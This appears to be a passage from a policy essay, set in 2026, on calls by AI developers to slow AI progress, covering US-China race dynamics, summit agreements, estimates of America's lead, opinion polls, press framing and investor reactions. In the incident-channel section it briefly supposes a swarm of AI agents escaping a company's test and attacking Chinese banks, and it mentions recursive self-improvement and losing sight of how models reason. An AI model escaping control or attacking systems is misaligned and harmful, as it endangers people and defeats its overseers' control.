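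Countries do sometimes accept an inferior position. About 190 have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five of them as nuclear powers. The others received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. Amodei's plan offers China nothing comparable, because he wants coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". Goldstein and Salib would use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal, so the United States could trade that pressure away. If the export controls will stay whatever China does, the United States can't offer to lift them in return for cooperation.

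Narrower agreements are easier because they don't depend on which country is ahead. Amodei told CBS News that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, since "even the Chinese don't want that". Shultz found the word "even" insulting, but the reasoning is sound, because an engineered virus could kill people in both countries whichever had the better models.

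### When talk of a race is itself a danger

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers. Talking about a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes AI sound like a contest with one winner and leaves less room to discuss shared risks. An actual race adds pressure to neglect safety and makes conflict more likely. Winning is also dangerous, because whoever first controlled a transformative technology could hold enormous power with few checks.

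The first danger has a precedent in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was actually ahead, but the warning helped justify building more missiles.

American officials described AI as a race with China in 2026. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in June that two Republicans, Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks, feared China was eroding America's lead. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins and "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

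Taken literally, that claim implies that almost any risk of a catastrophe is worth taking to win, because losing to China would be just as bad. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, teams that see losing this way have the highest level of enmity and take the greatest risks.

A few days later, Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". The year's best-known call for a slowdown thus repeated one of the administration's main arguments against slowing down. Amodei, who described his position on China to CBS News as "hawkish", may simply have believed the argument, or he may have hoped to reassure American officials. Either way, it gave readers who accepted it a reason to oppose the slowdown he was calling for.

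Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) questions whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. He found little evidence of a Chinese national effort to build it first, and worried that American talk of such an effort could prompt China to start one. China's later "AI Plus" plan fits his view, because it focuses on spreading AI through the economy. It aims for more than 70% of people and businesses to use AI agents and similar products by 2027.

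Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence and that AGI was only the start. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI, and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. These statements are good evidence that Chinese developers have the same goals as American ones, but weak evidence that the Chinese state has organised a race. They also don't show that the companies are moving faster than they think is safe.

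### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up racing even if each wants only to be safe. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened. For example, a country might build air defences because it fears its neighbour's bombers. The neighbour can no longer rely on its bombers to deter an invasion, so it builds more, and both countries end up spending a great deal without becoming safer.

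Amodei's time budget could fail in the same way. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and plans to spend three of those months on safety. To protect its lead, it tightens chip controls. Chinese leaders see a rival that is already ahead and trying to hold them back, so they invest heavily in domestic chips and tell their developers to test less. If this cuts the American lead to two months, the United States can no longer spend three months on safety without falling behind.

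A very large lead could be even more dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might attack American interests, disrupt American AI development or move against Taiwan before the companies' advantage became permanent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that treating AI as a contest with one winner makes a conflict over Taiwan more likely.

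A developer's warning could contribute to such a crisis, because foreign governments learn from it how close American companies believe they are to superhuman AI. Chinese leaders who believed Amodei's January forecast that AI might soon build its own successor would have had reason to hurry, to negotiate and, in the worst case, to attack. There is no public evidence that they considered attacking, and in September they agreed to talk.

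### Official replies and Chinese commentary

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised Amodei's essay within two days of its publication. This is the clearest official reply to the essay, but the ministry is responsible for trade and Amodei had asked Washington to cut off trade in chips, so its anger was predictable. The criticism is therefore poor evidence of whether China would accept a slowdown on other terms.

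State media are a less direct guide to official policy. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) appears to relay criticism from the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper that the Communist Party's press group publishes. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in publicising quarrels between Washington and Beijing. The criticism targeted Amodei's proposed restrictions and his claim about a Chinese lead, as the ministry's presumably did.

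Independent commentary focused more on the companies. CTB with Zhou Zhou argued that the American debate was really about who gets to define danger and write the rules. The article noted that Amodei's plan would slow development while preserving the companies' commercial advantages and America's technological lead. But it treated Huang's reassurances with equal suspicion, and objected mainly that the public had no part in the decision.

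Wallstreetcn's *RSI真的来了！*, a reprint from the Chinese AI outlet Xinzhiyuan, presented Pachocki's September essay as an alarm for all of humanity and agreed that no laboratory was ready to go at full speed. It also observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for slower research while each tried to reach superintelligence first. It described a competition between these two American companies and did not mention a Chinese rival.

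The two articles don't represent Chinese policy or Chinese opinion as a whole, but they suggest that the content of a warning affects its reception abroad. Pachocki had asked for international coordination and written about no longer being able to see how models reason, a problem that Chinese developers also face. Amodei had named the Chinese Communist Party as the main reason not to slow down too much. Chatham House likewise objected to using Anthropic's warning as a pretext for escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

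### Ten days in September

World leaders gathered at the UN General Assembly nine days after Amodei's essay. Aguirre (2026) recounts the main events in a Future of Life Institute statement, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

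Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. By Aguirre's account, they did not ask for a global limit on the speed of AI development, the most ambitious part of Amodei's proposal at home. The omission fits Amodei's doubts about verifying such a limit. Aguirre thought the week's proposals were too weak. He wanted every country to license AI systems before developers build them, halt recursive self-improvement and close its market to companies that fail basic safety requirements.

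Xi Jinping was in Washington that same week for a three-day summit with Trump. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). China's foreign ministry also announced both in its own account. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

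An incident channel is useful even to countries that are racing. Suppose a swarm of AI agents escapes from an American company's test and attacks Chinese banks. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had ordered the attack. A call from Washington explaining the accident, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and both kept building nuclear weapons. The AI channel likewise doesn't limit what either country develops.

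Xi said that AI must develop under human control, a more measured tone than Trump's, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". But Xi gave up nothing by calling for human control, and China, in second place, gains if the United States slows down, so his words are weak evidence that China would restrain its own developers.

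### Trump's refusal

Trump ruled out closer cooperation as soon as the summit ended. On 26 September he said that people who wanted to "put on brakes" were trying to stop American progress. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later, on the day he announced the White House accord, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

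Trump's argument is reasonable if cooperation means sharing technology, since the leader would give away more than it received. It is weaker against a joint limit on the speed of development, which needn't reveal how either country builds its models. Both Trump and Amodei want the United States to stay ahead, but Amodei thinks a large lead makes it possible to slow down, while Trump treats the lead as a reason not to.

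US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September of there being no day after tomorrow, but the administration kept talking to China. In November he described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) found no commitment to slow development. Bessent said the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

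Ten days before the summit agreement, Garekar (2026) predicted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant global cooperation was unlikely until a major incident occurred. The channel and the dialogue are modest enough that the prediction may still prove right, but they show that race rhetoric doesn't prevent all cooperation. Amodei praised the hotline in *Part 2*, though none of the announcements credits his essay, and the hacking incidents alone would have given both governments a reason to want a hotline.

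### Can the United States afford to slow down?

The answer depends on how far ahead the United States is, and estimates of its lead vary greatly with what they measure. An analysis cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder compares the total computing capacity of chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, with that of Nvidia's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) uses test scores to compare China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, with the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for cybersecurity alone.

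| What the estimate compares | China's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's computing capacity with Nvidia's, 2026 | 4% | The Decoder |
| The same, 2027 | 2% | The Decoder |
| The Horinger data centre with Colossus 2 | About 7% | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best public closed models | About 3 months behind | Raschka |
| Open-weight models with the best models at cybersecurity | 6–7 months behind | Epoch AI |

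China is far behind in chips but close behind in models. One reason for the difference is that the first two rows count only Huawei's chips, while Chinese developers also use Nvidia's. Anthropic attributes China's strong models to smuggled chips, computing power rented from foreign data centres, and distillation through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it wants Washington to stop all three, and the explanation leaves out the skill of Chinese researchers.

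By Amodei's rule, America's lead in models allows only a short slowdown. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait for every new model would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. That is longer than America's three-month lead in general ability, but shorter than its lead in cybersecurity. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for is longer than both leads, so China would overtake American developers if they took that long and China continued at its current pace.

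These figures could understate the American lead. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, though Chinese companies may too. Computing power will also matter more if AI takes over AI research, because automated researchers need chips to operate as well as to run experiments. A country with a small share of the world's chips could then fall behind quickly, even if its best model is now only three months behind American models.

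China might also slow down when the United States does. *America First* suggests that coordination among American laboratories alone might slow the frontier and preserve their lead, if Chinese models depend heavily on what American ones have already made public. For example, a Chinese developer can't train on a new Claude model's answers until Anthropic releases it. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Without that measurement, nobody can say whether a six-month American delay would shorten the lead by six months or hardly at all.

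The US government has since tightened the chip controls in a way that Amodei requested. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The timing doesn't show that his essay influenced the rule. The rule may lengthen the lead. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely.

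The controls also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to stop relying on American chips. In December DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' questions is easier than training a frontier model, so this doesn't mean Huawei can replace Nvidia. If it eventually does, the United States will have a smaller lead to use for safety work and will no longer be able to offer China chips in exchange for slowing its AI development.

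## How the public, the press and investors read the warnings

Governments answered the warnings in public, but it is not known what share of the public, journalists or investors sees them as signs of a race. In September 2026 pollsters asked Americans whether they feared AI, trusted its makers and wanted it to slow down, and one poll also measured how many thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. The results are more useful for judging whether people find the warnings sincere than whether they see a race.

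### What Americans told pollsters

Two national polls began on 24 September, twelve days after Amodei's essay. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the results of one, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) gives the results of the other. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* both cover a poll that Politico released on 16 September. In the summer, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done "(too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). The other questions in the table are paraphrases.

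| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Politico | September | Over 2,000 | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | At least moderate 63%, including 17% "almost certain" |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none 45% |
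| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | What should US companies do about the pace of AI? | Stop until someone can evaluate its safety 30%, slow down 47% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for AP-NORC and 3.5 for Quinnipiac and Annenberg.

Support for stopping AI depends on which alternatives a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four options, and more people chose slowing down than stopping. In Politico's poll, which apparently contrasted a pause with carrying on for the sake of AI's benefits, 48% wanted a pause. Some of them might have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This view is closer to the pacing Amodei asked for than to a complete halt, though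 probably few of the people who hold it have a particular law in mind.

Trump called the fears a hoax ten days before the AP-NORC poll began, but 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 76% of Democrats. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll also wanted new regulations and thought neither his administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

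The poll questions about China came closest to addressing a race. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% thought it was important to stay ahead of China, but Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) noted that the result didn't show how people ranked this against safety. People can also want the United States to win a race without thinking that Amodei's essay is evidence of one.

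In Annenberg's earlier survey, from February and March, only 5% expected AI to have a positive impact on US competition with China, while 43% expected a negative one and 30% were unsure. Such answers are hard to interpret, because people could have answered "negative" if they feared that China would win or that the rivalry would become dangerous.

### Distrust of the speaker, belief in the danger

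Politico's poll is the most direct evidence of whether the public thinks the warnings are sincere. Landymore reported that 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning about existential risks as a marketing stunt. The other 74% didn't necessarily think the warnings were sincere, because some may have been unsure or suspected another motive, such as a wish to weaken competitors.

Many people seem to distrust the speakers without dismissing what they say. If Politico and Quinnipiac had questioned the same people, at least

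74% − 26% = 48%

would have had little or no trust in AI leaders but would not have called their warnings a stunt. The polls had different samples, so this is only a rough guide. But the combination makes sense. A person might think that Altman truly fears superintelligence and also that he can't be trusted to build it.

The poll suggests that much of the public agrees with AI leaders about the danger. Landymore went further, concluding that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", but people could have formed their views from news of the attack on Hugging Face, from films or from their own experience with chatbots. To find out whether they believed the executives, a pollster would have to ask where their fear came from.

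### Did the warnings change opinions?

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both of its 2026 surveys, so it can measure changes in opinion better than most pollsters. Between the surveys, Anthropic announced Mythos, Amodei published his June essay and the government forced Fable 5 offline. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2.

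Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas, however, rose from 49% to 61%. So the public did change its mind about AI in those months, but on a local issue that the developers' warnings hardly mentioned.

Quinnipiac's results were similar even after the September essays. In its poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, while opposition to a local data centre rose from 65% to 72%. The question about daily life is a poor test of how people respond to warnings about superintelligence, though, because someone could become much more afraid of extinction and still expect AI to help them day to day.

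In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after a week of warnings in September. The warnings may have contributed, but concern was already growing elsewhere. In August, Tangermann's *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (2026) reported that a Pew Research Center poll in the United States had found AI scepticism crossing a symbolic threshold for the first time. Comparing polls from before and after an essay can't separate its effect from that trend, or from the hacking incidents that Amodei was responding to.

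AI researchers can judge technical claims better than most of the public, and they share some of its unease. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of those surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result doesn't show that they trust the executives either, since many of them can form a view from the research.

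### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a common criticism of extinction warnings, that they draw attention away from problems AI already causes. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. To isolate the effect of the message, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Participants then rated how much various risks concerned them.

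The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. Quinnipiac had a similar finding in 2026, with 52% of Americans more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, which holds that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other problems. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a senator who worries equally about extinction and biased hiring software may still have time to hold a hearing on only one of them. The participants also read headlines in a survey, which is quite different from hearing the same warning for months from executives, politicians and friends.

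Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment that varies the speaker of the 2026 warnings. Researchers could show everyone the same paragraph about self-improving AI but attribute it at random to Amodei, a university professor or a government scientist. If 60% found the professor sincere but only 45% found Amodei sincere, the 15-point gap would measure how much credibility he loses because of who he is. The researchers could also add a sentence about rival companies to half of the copies, then ask whether the developers were moving faster than they themselves thought safe. That would show whether people infer a race from the warning alone or only when it mentions rivals.

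### Six reports on one weekend

No content analysis of the 2026 coverage appears to exist, so it is unclear how often journalists presented the warnings as a matter of safety, self-interest or competition. Six reports from 14 and 15 September on how investors reacted to Amodei's essay that month illustrate the possible framings. This comparison uses only their headlines and opening summaries.

Four of the six presented the call for a slowdown mainly as a response to danger. Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump* (2026) mentioned threats to humanity, and The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) cited growing safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown* (2026) referred to AI's potential role in destroying humanity. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) wrote that a debate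 about existential risk had finally reached the stock market.

*Акции ИИ-компаний падают на фоне призывов затормозить развитие нейросетей*, from the Russian business station's site BFM.ru, emphasised self-interest, with experts calling the panic an attempt to escape competitive pressure and protect the companies' finances. Only AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) had the word "race" in its headline. Journalists often use "the AI race" as a name for the industry, so counting the word would overestimate how many of them thought the developers were moving faster than was safe.

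The six reports are not a random sample, and reports about share prices probably differ from reports about politics. One of the six emphasised self-interest. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from below 1% to about 64%, so six reports are far too few. A proper study would draw several hundred articles at random from a news database, have at least two people sort them independently using written definitions, and report how often they agreed.

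### The Monday after the essay

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so American investors could not trade on it until Monday, 14 September. By the end of that day, according to The News International, Nvidia had fallen 3.3%, the chipmaker AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%. A Nasdaq index fund lost only 0.5%.

Shares in some of the chipmakers' biggest customers rose. Roytburg found Alphabet, Google's parent company, up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft up 1.6% and Meta up about 1.4%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said these companies could stop adding data centres if AI progress slowed and keep earning money from those they already had. For example, a company that takes in $100 billion in cash and spends $80 billion of it on data centres keeps $20 billion. If it halved that spending, it would keep $60 billion, and its suppliers would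 lose $40 billion in sales.

Investors had other reasons to sell that day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt reached 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. Those pressures could explain a general fall, but they don't easily explain why chipmakers fell while Microsoft and Meta rose. That split is better evidence than the overall fall that investors took a slowdown seriously.

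Selling Nvidia shares did not show whether investors thought Amodei was sincere. Those who expected less spending on chips had a reason to sell, whether spending would fall because of a real fear of superintelligence or because of a cartel.

The two analysts Roytburg quoted both read the warnings in terms of competition. Luria said that either everybody would race ahead or everybody would agree to slow down, and he doubted that the slowdown was real because no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, expected Meta and other developers to use any slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, and noted that China was not slowing. Luria described something close to a stag hunt, but two analysts are too few to show how common that view was on Wall Street.

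### What an event study would need

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a share price. They first use past data, often from a hundred or more trading days, to learn how the share usually moves with the market. They then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat and β measures how strongly it follows the market. Suppose Nvidia's α is zero and its β is 1.8, meaning that it usually falls 1.8% when the market falls 1%. These figures are illustrative. With the market down 0.5%, Nvidia should have fallen 0.9% on 14 September, so its abnormal return was

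−3.3% − (1.8 × −0.5%) = −2.4%.

If Nvidia's abnormal returns typically vary by about 2% a day, a fall of 2.4% is unremarkable. Adding AMD, Micron and Sandisk would help less than it seems, because chipmakers' shares tend to move together for reasons unrelated to the essay. A study would also need to allow for oil prices and interest rates. Even then, it would measure the effect of all the weekend's news, not just the essay, because Altman and Musk had backed Amodei before the market opened.

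Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in September, so investors could react only by trading shares in other companies. Anthropic's shares were trading by 30 November, when they rose after news of the training delay. But they had traded for only six full days, too few to establish how their price normally moved. Investors may have welcomed the delay as a sign that Anthropic could withstand it, or the shares may have been recovering from their fall the week before.

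The larger fall in AI shares came between those two announcements. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) linked the sell-off to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

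When share prices fell on 5 November, nearly eight weeks had passed since Amodei's September essay, and his next was more than three weeks away. The warnings might have had an indirect effect, for instance by making voters more hostile to AI, but share prices can't be used to distinguish that hostility from anger over electricity bills or jobs. Matching dates is no more reliable, because METR published its assessment of Anthropic the same day, and anyone going only by dates could blame the fall on a report that few investors may have read.
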